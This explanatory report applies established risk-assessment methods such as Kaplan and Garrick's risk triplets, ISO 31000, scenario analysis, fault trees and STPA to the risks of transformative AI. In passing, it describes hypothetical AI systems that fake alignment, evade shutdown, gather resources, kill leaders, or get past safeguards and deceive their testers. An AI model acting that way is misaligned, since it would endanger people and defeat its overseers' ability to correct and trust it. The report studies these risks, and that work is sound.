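# Assessing the risks of transformative AI with standard risk-assessment methods

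## What risk assessment is and why it is applied to AI

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong in an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be, so that people can decide what to do about it. Nuclear engineers, aerospace engineers, insurers and public-safety agencies developed its methods. In the 2020s, several researchers have argued that these methods should also be applied to AI, especially AI that could change society as a whole.

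This kind of AI is commonly called transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as future AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this with three other definitions and found all four somewhat ambiguous. Their reading of economic history nevertheless shows that Karnofsky's definition sets a high bar. On that reading, electricity and the internal combustion engine greatly changed daily life, but neither changed civilisation as much as farming did or raised measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution. They also count a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. The definition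 does not require AI to have a human-like mind or specify whether the change is good.

So an assessor has three kinds of outcome to weigh. AI may be net-negative, leaving people worse off than they would have been without it, in the extreme case through catastrophe. It may be net-positive, leaving them better off despite its harms. Or its effects, good and bad, may be much smaller than forecasters predicted.

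### Three questions

A definition of risk that writers on AI still use comes from two consultants on nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An analyst answers by drawing up a table with one line per scenario. Line i holds a description of the scenario (sᵢ), its probability (pᵢ) and a measure of the damage (xᵢ), and the risk R is the whole table:

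R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both give one expected death, but they are very different situations. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve showing, for any level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The analyst builds it by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst. Much of the argument about AI concerns the most damaging scenarios, at the far end of the curve, which a single average hides.

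A hazard is a source of danger, which is different from a risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. In the notation above, a hazard is the table without the probabilities. Published work on AI often describes hazards without estimating those probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill describes a hazard, but it doesn't show who would use the skill, against which target, or how that would lead to harm.

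The probabilities in the table are degrees of belief. Kaplan and Garrick define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a blindfolded person has of drawing number 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The same scale applies to events that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick argue that probability is the only thing to use when there is too little data, although some people give the lack of data as a reason not to use it.

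Kaplan and Garrick also responded to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known American estimate of nuclear accident risks. Critics said that any list of scenarios is incomplete, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is incomplete, and proposed adding an "other" category and asking what evidence bears on its probability. They also pointed out that the alternatives to building reactors have unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone can't decide between the options. This is true, but the unlisted scenarios may well not be equally bad when one option is a new technology and the other is familiar.

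### The standard steps

Many organisations use *Risk management* (2018), an international guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), known as ISO 31000. An assessor first sets the scope, the context and the criteria for judging a risk. The assessment itself has three steps: identification, which finds and records what could happen; analysis, which works out how likely each item is and what would follow from it; and evaluation, which compares the result with the criteria. The organisation then chooses and carries out a response, which ISO calls treatment. A companion standard, IEC 31010, catalogues techniques for the steps, from brainstorming to fault trees.

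During identification, a company about to release an AI model might find that criminals could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. During analysis, the company would estimate how often such attacks succeed with and without the model, and how many deaths and how much financial loss each one causes. During evaluation, it would compare the difference with a limit that it or a regulator had set beforehand. If the risk exceeded the limit, treatment could mean refusing certain requests, screening customers or holding the model back.

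The answers don't have to be numbers. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell reserves the term "risk analysis" for numerical assessments. She notes that qualitative assessments generally end by describing a risk with adjectives, such as "small" or bigger than some other risk.

### Whether a benefit can be a risk

Specialists disagree about whether risk includes good outcomes. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and adds that the effect can be "positive, negative or both", so an unexpectedly large benefit counts as a risk. Safety engineers mostly use a narrower definition. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for committees that write product standards, better known as Guide 51, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Harm here includes only injury to people and damage to property or the environment.

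Even a single regulator, the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), uses both senses. Its *Risk* entry on its common safety method counts only accidents and incidents that result in harm, while its *Risk* entry on safety culture repeats ISO's wording. Hubbard (2020) complains in *The Failure of Risk Management* that professions hold "mutually exclusive" ideas of risk and sometimes don't notice that they do.

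Project managers have debated whether "risk" should include good outcomes. In *Danger ahead?* (Hatfield and Hillson 2008), Michael Hatfield rejected "upside risk" on several grounds. He argued that dictionaries and ordinary speakers use "risk" only for bad things. He also objected that David Hillson's definition of risk, any uncertainty that matters, would make all of management part of risk management. Finally, he thought upsides enter a risk analysis only to offset a larger body of downsides, and that projects where the two cancel out, so that no reserve is needed, are very rare. Hillson replied that analysts already estimate a best case as well as a worst case, and that a process that works for threats can also work for opportunities.

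Kaplan and Garrick had agreed with Hatfield decades earlier. In their example, an heir who will receive either one million dollars or two million, depending on the auditors, faces uncertainty but is hardly at risk. Even Hillson criticises ISO's phrasing. In a note from his consultancy, Risk Doctor (2020), he points out that if risk is an effect, then delays and accidents are themselves risks, whereas a risk should be something that may never happen. Aven (2011), in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology*, found several failings in the vocabulary on which ISO 31000 is based. The wording may still change, as a third edition of ISO's *Risk management* has reached the committee draft stage. The draft of a related standard, on quality management, already separates risk from opportunity more clearly, according to DNV's *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released*.

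For AI, the choice of definition changes the assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 99 per cent chance of saving ten million lives through new medicines and a 1 per cent chance of killing a hundred million people. Under the broad definition, an assessor nets good against bad, finds 9.9 million expected lives saved and 1 million expected deaths, and judges the project excellent. This averaging can easily hide a possible catastrophe. Under the narrow definition in Guide 51, the assessor has to ask whether a 1 per cent chance of a hundred million deaths is tolerable. ISO/IEC let a product's usefulness and cost affect what counts as tolerable, so the assessor can still consider the medicines, but only as part of that judgement and never as an estimated quantity. The benefits can therefore easily go uncounted.

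If a forecast overestimates AI's impact and the industry dwindles, this does little harm in Guide 51's sense. But it would have a large negative effect on the objectives of a government that had rebuilt its schools and power grid around that forecast.

ISO's definition also raises the question of whose objectives count. A developer whose objective is to reach the market first, for example, could list a safety review as a risk. Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 partly because ISO 31000 is meant for organisations managing their own affairs, while the risks of advanced AI fall on society at large. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) also reserve "risk" for harm in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, without ruling out the broader usage. Reserving the word for harm seems best for transformative AI, provided the assessor also estimates the benefits with the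 same care and calls them benefits.

### How the methods entered the AI debate

Barrett and colleagues wrote practical guidance for including catastrophic risks in the voluntary AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was preparing. The argument for using risk management to settle the public dispute about AI came a little later and had a political purpose.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who work on AI ethics were angry. The law professor Ryan Calo answered that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, the decay of information and the exploitation of natural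 resources. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, thought the dispute over which risks to prioritise would look strange to professional risk managers, who routinely deal with very different risks at the same time. They used a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, to compare the risks. They rated runaway AI that ends in extinction as low in likelihood and very high in impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in overall impact. They rated environmental harm from data centres as likely too, with a medium or low impact compared with that of an industry such as construction. They offered these ratings as a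 hypothetical illustration, and risk matrices have faults as measuring instruments. The grid's modest benefit is that it shows bias and extinction together, without excluding either.

Assessors of existential risks can make two errors, which were described in a 1989 article. They can miss a real risk ("non-perception") or imagine one that does not exist. The Center for AI Safety fears the first error, and its critics fear the second. Missing a risk could end in catastrophe, while exaggerating one could lead to precautions that do more harm than the danger they guard against and to the loss of AI's potential benefits.

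Sætra and Danaher list four standard responses to a risk once it has been placed on the grid. A company that reads the extinction warning could tolerate the risk for now; treat it, by changing its systems or practices to reduce it; transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer; or terminate the activity, at least temporarily, as the open letter demanded. They remark that transfer is a good option for corporations but not for society. If the harm falls on everyone, society has nobody to transfer the risk to.

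The response should also be in proportion to the risk. They compare this to a chemicals firm, where competent managers would work on both the spills it faces this year and the longer-run threat to its whole carbon-heavy business.

### The objection that measuring is political

Some critics reject the risk-assessment grid itself. According to Sætra and Danaher, these critics see the idea that anyone can measure risks objectively as already a political position. They also argue that choosing which risks to assess favours some people's concerns over others', and that discussing a future at length may help to make it respectable. On this view, the useful questions are about motive and power. The linguist Emily Bender holds that people focused on extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go further and trace the concern with extinction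 to an ideology grounded in eugenics.

Sætra and Danaher reply that the critics could make much of their case within the framework. Someone who thinks extinction gets too much attention can argue that those who warn of it overweight the risk, and that attention is scarce. The other side can answer these claims, and the two might then agree to acknowledge the extinction risk and tolerate it, or find that there is enough attention for other risks too. Sætra and Danaher ask both sides to separate the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of talking about it. They concede that the harshest critics are unlikely to work through a risk matrix with their opponents, and hope at most for a truce on shared aims such as audits of algorithms.

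The reply deals well with the complaint about scarce attention, but less well with the deeper, political objection. Kaplan and Garrick did not believe that risk exists apart from an observer. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. "Absolute risk", they wrote, always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk. The observers in this example differ in what they know, and people can share knowledge. The political objection, by contrast, is about who picks the scenarios and what counts as damage. More evidence will not settle that, so an assessor has to state those choices openly, where others can contest them.

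### How AI differs from a reactor

There is also a technical reason to doubt that these methods transfer to AI. An analyst who studies a reactor can look up how often pumps and valves have failed, and can trace a failure through a plant that engineers designed part by part. Touzet and colleagues explain that advanced AI has little historical data, and that developers "grow" it by fitting billions or trillions of adjustable numbers to data rather than assembling it from components whose functions they understand. The developers have no complete blueprint of its internal logic, and outside researchers often lack access even to the numbers.

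The other difficulty is predicting how AI systems will behave. Laboratory tests are unlikely to establish how a system will act in other settings, with other users, or among other AI systems, and developers keep replacing the systems in the meantime. Touzet and colleagues class most of this uncertainty as epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and that study can in principle reduce it. But they expect it to persist for as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

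They still recommend that assessors write out the steps from hazard to harm, estimate each one, state the uncertainty, and revise the estimates as test results and incidents come in. In all five of the older industries that Touzet and colleagues examined, from nuclear power to finance, assessors combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events that society finds unacceptable. The opacity of AI systems makes such guarantees difficult, so AI assessors have to rely more on the estimates.

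## Defining the decision and the three kinds of outcome

Before estimating anything, an assessor has to settle who is deciding, what their options are, what period and baseline to use, and whose welfare counts. Most of the answers are obvious for a company releasing a single product, but not for transformative AI, where changing one of them can make a good outcome count as a bad one.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories about the future of AI that British civil servants can use to test their policies. In one, Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029. Health care improves and productivity rises dramatically, but unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels and most of the profits go abroad.

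### What to settle first

The British government might well call this a bad outcome, but the American government might not, since the two companies that dominate the market are American. The decision-maker's position also limits what it can do. Britain can tax, regulate and buy AI, but it can't decide whether an American company trains a larger model.

The options determine which futures are worth studying. When Britain's health department adapted the five stories for its own planning, it kept only the three in which AI becomes very capable. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the question was how the health system should use it. That choice makes sense if every option is a way of using powerful AI. But if one option is to spend heavily on preparing for powerful AI, the department has dropped the two stories in which it might regret the spending.

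The period an assessment covers can reverse its conclusion. *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures. In the one called Take-off, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030 and the economy is booming. The scenario then has two possible endings, one of which leads to abundance. In the other, AI systems that had only seemed to share their developers' goals start killing political and corporate leaders in early 2032. An assessment that stops at 2030 gives both endings the same score. A short period can also make AI look less important than it is. In the British scenario called Slow Burn, AI adds little to growth by 2030, but growth could pick up in the following decade if organisations learn to use it.

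The definition of a net-negative outcome compares people's situation with what it would have been without AI, rather than with their situation in the past. Suppose that average income rises by 10 per cent over ten years with AI but would have risen by 15 per cent without it. People are richer than they were, but AI has made them worse off than they would have been. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, so no decision made now can bring back a world without AI. A practical baseline is therefore a world in which AI becomes no more capable than it is on the day of the decision.

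The British scenarios differ in leaving out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. But a reader who treats them as forecasts will probably expect too much harm, since ministers are unlikely to do nothing for years.

That leaves the questions of whose welfare counts and how to measure it. *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes two worlds with much the same technology. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and widens access to health care and education. In AI-Dystopia, it strengthens surveillance and enriches a tiny elite while many people lose their jobs. The post adds that different people could give the same future either name, depending on whether they look at the people it lifts out of poverty or at the inequality that remains.

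The choice of measure matters just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts in which rapid progress adds ten years to life expectancy. An assessor who measures health and income would record an enormous gain, while one who measures happiness might record almost none. The Take-off story in which humans lose control ends with a future that would also score very well on average health and comfort. The survivors live in comfortable enclaves with flawless health, but they can never leave, and by 2196 there are only 220 million of them.

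### Why the three categories overlap

The three categories can overlap, because "net-negative" and "net-positive" describe whether AI's overall effect is harmful or beneficial, while "overestimated" means the effect is smaller than someone forecast. If forecasters promise a new industrial revolution and AI turns out to be a fairly useful office tool, the outcome is both net-positive and overestimated.

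Aaronson and Barak reduce this problem by sorting outcomes first by the size of AI's effects. In AI-Fizzle, the smallest of their worlds, AI soon stalls and has limited effects "for both good and bad". If AI instead causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, the result is Futurama if the effects are good and AI-Dystopia if they are bad. If AI becomes something like an alien civilisation, the result is Singularia if it treats humans kindly and Paperclipalypse if it wipes them out.

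Surveys often measure only whether respondents expect AI's effects to be good or bad, not how large they expect those effects to be. Elon University's *Experts’ answers to questions about AI’s impact on individuals and society* reports how around 250 experts judged AI's likely effects on 25 aspects of life by 2040, on a scale from far more negative than positive to far more positive than negative. An expert who expects AI to change almost nothing and one who expects it to cure and kill on a vast scale could both choose the middle answer, "equally positive and negative".

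Writers judge the size of AI's effect by at least two standards. Aaronson and Barak call AI a fizzle if it disappoints "current expectations", meaning those of 2023. *AI-Fizzle*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses their term but requires the effect to be smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. If forecasters in 2023 expected AI to have ten times the effect of the industrial revolution and it only equaled that revolution, it would be a fizzle by the first standard but not by the second.

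This category tests a forecast, so the assessor should specify one with a number and a date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports such forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. If the share in 2030 is still 5 per cent, that forecast was an overestimate, regardless of how AI has affected people's welfare. Forecasts can change, so the assessor also has to say which version is being tested. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel returned in 2026 to a question it had first answered in summer 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

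Forecasters can also err in the other direction, and none of the three categories covers that error. The same panel gave a 60 per cent chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, about 14 years before the end of the forecast period, an AI-assisted proof settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

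### A table of size and direction

The remedy is to record size and direction separately and derive the category from both. B is the total benefit of AI over the chosen period and H is the total harm, measured in the same unit against the same baseline. The size of the impact is B + H, and its direction is the sign of B − H. Size must be a sum because if AI saved ten million lives and ended ten million others, the difference would be zero even though the impact would be large.

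The table places four cases, with invented numbers, against a forecast F of 100 units.

| | Harms outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Less than half the forecast size** | Modest growth with serious misuse: B = 15, H = 30 | Modest growth with little harm: B = 20, H = 5 |
| **At least half the forecast size** | A boom that ends in catastrophe: B = 60, H = 500 | Large gains with heavy losses for some groups: B = 90, H = 60 |

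Three rules, applied in order, then put every outcome in exactly one category:

1. If H exceeds B by more than a limit fixed in advance, the outcome is net-negative, whatever anyone forecast.
2. If not, and B + H is less than half of F, the forecast overestimated AI's impact.
3. Everything else is net-positive if B is greater than H, and net-negative if it isn't.

The "half" and the limit are conventions, and another assessor could choose differently. What matters is choosing them before seeing the results.

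The first rule is needed for the case of modest growth with serious misuse. The net loss of 15 units exceeds the limit of 10, so the outcome counts as net-negative. Without the rule, it would count only as an overestimate, because its total of 45 is less than half the forecast. More extreme forecasts make this problem worse. If someone had promised unlimited wealth, an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people might also count only as an overestimate.

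Modest growth with little harm, which totals 25, counts as an overestimate against the forecast of 100. Against a sceptic's forecast of 30, the same outcome counts as net-positive, because 25 is more than half of 30. The category should depend on the forecast, because it describes how what happened compares with what was predicted.

An outcome with large gains (B = 90) and heavy losses for some groups (H = 60) is net-positive by 30 units. If the assessor counts the losses double because they fall on people with little to spare, H becomes 120 and the outcome is net-negative by 30, even though the assessor has learned nothing new about AI. The assessor should therefore publish B, H and the weights next to the category, along with who gains and who loses.

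### How three scenario sets were made

Governments and think tanks have already written many scenarios that an assessor could sort this way. The British and European sets both use morphological analysis, which means listing the uncertain factors and their possible combinations, then removing the combinations that make no sense.

The Government Office for Science first developed its AI scenarios in 2023, with more than 70 experts. The team took five factors, each with two extremes, which gave 32 possible combinations. It cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition used six factors: AI's capability, who develops and can access it, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. The team scored each factor from 1 to 5, rewrote all the scenarios and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

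The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The staff reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten stories and took comments from 20 experts, none with direct ties to industry. The published set has five stories with two endings each.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), asked a narrower question: how capable will AI be in 2030? They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and extended recent trends. One trend is the length of software tasks, measured by how long a human expert takes, that AI completes more than half the time. This length had been doubling about every seven months. Their four scenarios differ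 in what happens next:

- Progress Stalls: the length doubles once more and stops, at 4 hours.
- Progress Slows: each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, and the length reaches 2 days.
- Progress Continues: the pace holds, and the length reaches 24 days.
- Progress Accelerates: each doubling comes 10 per cent faster than the last, and the length passes a month.

### What the sets leave out

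Hobbs and colleagues describe what AI could do but not the direction of its impact (whether people would be better off), so their scenarios fit the rows of the table but not its columns. Even the choice of row is uncertain, because highly capable AI may not have a large impact. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will find more users, but it acknowledges that law, cost or public distrust could keep adoption low.

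The British set also has no scenario in which AI stops improving. Even its lowest capability score means systems much more capable than those of 2026. A department that wants to examine a standstill has to use the OECD paper.

The Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out a scenario in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. Its staff wanted to keep the set small and thought misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think the omitted scenario unlikely. That is a fair choice for a planning exercise, but it means the share of scenarios with a given outcome is not an estimate of that outcome's probability. Freely available models lead to trouble more often in the set than they might in reality.

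They also excluded any AI arms race in which AI can't automate its own research, reasoning that governments would not then treat AI as a national security priority. The British story Open Frontier seems to conflict with this, at least in part. In it, AI progress slows, yet the world splits into American and Chinese spheres, states wage cyberwarfare, and conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of computing power.

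### Placing the scenarios in the table

To compare the sets, an assessor needs one forecast for all of them. The table below uses the forecast that by about 2030, AI agents will do much of the work in offices and visibly raise economic growth. The placings are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Size against the forecast | Net-negative | Depends on the period or on whose welfare counts | Net-positive | No direction given |
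|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Much smaller** | Open Frontier; Decentralised mayhem | Slow Burn | A bright winter | Progress Stalls; Progress Slows |
| **About as large, or larger** | Hot war; Multipolar world; Loss of control | Transformation Economy; Take-Off; Silicon blackmail; Unstable pause | Augmented Growth; The agent economy; Licensed utopia; The cognitive revolution | Progress Continues; Progress Accelerates |

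The European endings show that how far AI advances is a poor guide to whether the outcome is good or bad. "A bright winter" and "Decentralised mayhem" both begin with AI running into technical limits. In the first, people get cheap, modest tools and time to adapt. In the second, a late improvement reaches freely available models, hackers remove the safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms shops and local governments.

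Open Frontier is close to the case of modest growth with serious misuse. AI raises growth somewhat, while rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown. The British authors don't estimate the net effect, and a reader who thinks the attacks are manageable could move Open Frontier to the right.

The third column contains the futures whose classification depends on how the assessment is framed. In Silicon blackmail, the American economy grows faster while American firms suspend services in Europe, so the verdict depends on where one lives. In the British Take-Off, growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom, but an AI system with concealed goals controls critical infrastructure. The possible devastation in that scenario comes after 2030, so an assessment that ends in 2030 would miss it. The narrative of Unstable pause stops in 2031, just as America and China start to relax their agreed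 limits.

### Why the authors give no probabilities

None of the three sets assigns probabilities. The Government Office for Science puts them outside its scope and adds that uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by gathering data or calculating probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view, that scarce data is exactly when to use probability. Hobbs and colleagues say the evidence is too thin for accurate forecasts, but they report that the levels their experts expected for 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, which amounts to a rough probability judgement. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it.

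Describing possible futures without estimating their likelihood is good enough for testing a plan. If a plan would fail in Take-Off, its owner will want to know about that failure regardless of whether the chance of Take-Off is 2 per cent or 20. Choosing between costly options is harder without some idea of how likely each future is.

The five stories also can't be given probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, because they overlap. The British authors expect the real future to mix elements of all five. Anyone who wants probabilities has to sort the futures into mutually exclusive categories first.

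Aaronson and Barak declined to give odds for their five worlds, but the forecasting site Metaculus invited its users to do so in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). In a 2025 snapshot, users gave Futurama 29.9 per cent, AI-Dystopia 26.3 per cent and Singularia 18.3 per cent. Futurama and AI-Dystopia together received more than half of the total, yet Aaronson and Barak say these two could be the same future seen by different people. The forecasters may therefore disagree about what will happen with AI, or only about which name fits the future they expect.

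### What 2026 has overtaken

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate, according to the evaluator METR. The Progress Stalls scenario allows only 4 hours in 2030. By December 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is close to the 2 days that the Progress Slows scenario allows for 2030.

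The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its stories in April 2025. In its Plateau story, progress levels off by late 2026 because developers lack data and investors lose interest, but this has not happened. In its Big AI story, Chinese developers are more than a year behind by early 2027, whereas in December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind.

Even the British set, published in June 2026, already looks dated at the lower end. Its lowest capability score describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs by itself. The year's results in mathematics cast doubt on that limit, although computers can check answers in mathematics, and the set predicted that AI would do best in fields where they can.

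AI can no longer stall at its 2025 level, but its impact could still be small. In Slow Burn, AI's economic effect stays small partly because of legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition. A model's ability to prove a theorem doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

### The example used from here on

Suppose that a government must choose a policy on AI for the next ten years. Leading developers work on its territory, so its choice matters. It has three options:

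- **Unrestricted development.** Developers train and release what they like, under existing law.
- **Development with required safeguards.** Developers may go on, but must test their models, secure them against theft and monitor their use. This costs 1 per cent of GDP a year. In an economy of 3 trillion dollars, that is 30 billion dollars.
- **A halt to training more capable models.** People may keep using the models that exist, and companies may find new uses for them.

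The baseline is a world in which AI becomes no more capable than it is on the day of the decision. Halting domestic development doesn't guarantee this, because developers abroad may continue. The assessment counts the welfare of the country's residents over the ten years. It lists effects on foreigners and later generations separately, so readers can see whether including them would change the decision.

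The three categories describe what unrestricted development would lead to: a net-negative outcome, a net-positive one, or an impact much smaller than forecast. The government doesn't know which of these would happen, but it can work out how each option would perform in each case.

Tying the categories to one option avoids mistaking a policy's success for a forecasting error. If a halt prevented both a catastrophe and a set of new medicines, AI's effects over the ten years would be small, and someone looking back might wrongly conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated.

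## Finding the ways AI could cause catastrophe

The government in the example cannot compare its three options until it knows what could go wrong under each. It needs a list of pathways, the chains of events that lead from a hazard to a harm. One pathway might lead from a model's skill at hacking to a long power cut. Omissions are hard to fix later, because nobody will estimate the probability of a pathway that isn't on the list.

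Other industries have many techniques for listing what could go wrong. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, found more than 100 techniques and selected ten. They left out techniques for checking hardware and routine staff work, because at the time neither hardware failures nor staff mistakes seemed likely to start an AI catastrophe. They wrote for companies, but governments can use the same techniques. They stress that the ten are not enough, and that companies also need to test directly what their models can do.

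### Why fault trees and event trees fall short

Reactor engineers have long used two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Suppose a plant overheats only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of overheating is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches on what could happen next, such as whether the alarm sounds and whether the operator reacts in time. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

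Both calculations need a list of components, a failure rate for each and a map of how they connect. AI developers lack these because they train their models instead of assembling them from parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adds that a capable model, unlike a pump, can look for ways around its safeguards and may find one that the designers never considered. If it gets past one safeguard, it may well get past a second by the same means, and multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 would then understate the risk.

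Koessler and Schuett add that the trees reduce everything to yes-or-no events in straight chains, while an AI catastrophe would probably also involve markets, politics and competition between companies. They therefore think the trees are too simple to use alone, although a 2017 review by Barrett and Baum had recommended both kinds for AI. Koessler and Schuett seem right about the arithmetic, but a tree is still a good way to set out a scenario step by step so that others can see which step they doubt. Wisakanto and colleagues keep both kinds for that purpose.

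### Four ways to build the list

A group can also use scenario analysis, which produced the British and European stories about AI's future, to find risks. The group goes through each combination of uncertain factors and asks what risks it would create. Suppose the factors are whether people can freely download the strongest models and whether developers must test them before release. In the future with free downloads and no testing, the group may notice that a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw cannot recall the model. But the technique gives no guidance on which factors to pick, so if nobody thinks of the one that will matter most for AI, every scenario will omit it. There is also little evidence that scenarios built this way come true.

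Scenarios are also poor at showing how risks contribute to one another. In causal mapping, a group writes down events connected with a problem, sorts them into clusters and draws arrows from causes to effects. Koessler and Schuett describe a map for a project to connect renewable energy to a local grid, on which missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants who declined to join all led to higher costs. Arrows can also form loops, which a tree can't show. For example, a rival's release might push a company to shorten its safety tests and release early, which then pushes the rival to do the same. The finished map shows which events influence many others, but it normally doesn't include probabilities, and for AI the group may have little evidence for many of the arrows.

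Bow-tie analysis maps the safeguards around one unwanted event. The group writes the event in the middle of the page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers meant to prevent the event go between it and each cause, and barriers meant to limit the damage go between it and each consequence. The finished drawing looks like a bow tie and makes it easy to spot a cause with no barrier. Koessler and Schuett consider the technique quick and simple, but it assumes straight chains of cause and effect and often records only what people already know. The diagram also doesn't show whether an AI system could defeat two barriers with one trick.

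System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, takes much more work. It is based on the idea that parts can cause an accident by interacting badly, even when none of them has broken. Analysts choose a system, list the losses they want to avoid, and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. It could be missing when needed, harmful in the circumstances, badly timed, or too long or too short. For example, an aircraft's crew may not brake by hand when the automatic brake is braking too little. One possible reason is that the wheel-speed signals briefly drop to zero during a skid, which misleads the controllers.

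For a company training a model, the controllers are its engineers and automatic shutdown mechanisms, and the signals come from tests of the model. STPA leads analysts to ask what would happen if the model behaved deceptively in those tests. They produce a long table of unsafe actions and the reasons for them. However, they include only things the organisation has some control over, so the technique is of little help with a model that strangers have already downloaded. Specialists also disagree about whether STPA finds more causes than simpler techniques or only different ones. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with a bow-tie and saving STPA for complicated cases.

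### From aspects of the system to harms

All four techniques depend on somebody thinking of the right events. Wisakanto and colleagues try to make this less a matter of luck. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method from nuclear power and aerospace that breaks an accident into steps, estimates each step and combines the estimates. Since an AI system has no parts list, the assessor works through a list of its aspects, in four categories:

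- **Capabilities:** what the system can do, such as plan or reason.
- **Domain knowledge:** what it knows that could enable harm, such as biology or human psychology.
- **Affordances:** what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use the internet.
- **Impact domains:** where harm could occur, whether to individuals, society or the natural world.

The assessor divides each category further, down to individual hazards. The assessor imagines one aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harms become possible. The assessor looks for harm from the system's successes as well as its failures. For instance, a system that plans well but understands side effects poorly could carry out an unsafe plan efficiently.

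Aspects can also be dangerous in combination. Strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that no two of them would. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since 50 aspects make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine pairs, at least in the deeper versions of the assessment. For larger groups, assessors rely on threats that people have already catalogued or imagined, so they are most likely to miss unfamiliar ones.

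Next, the assessor traces each hazard forward until it reaches a harm. For the government in the example, one pathway might look like this:

1. **Source aspect:** a model knows how to write code and can use the internet.
2. **Hazard near the source:** criminals can use the model to get past security controls.
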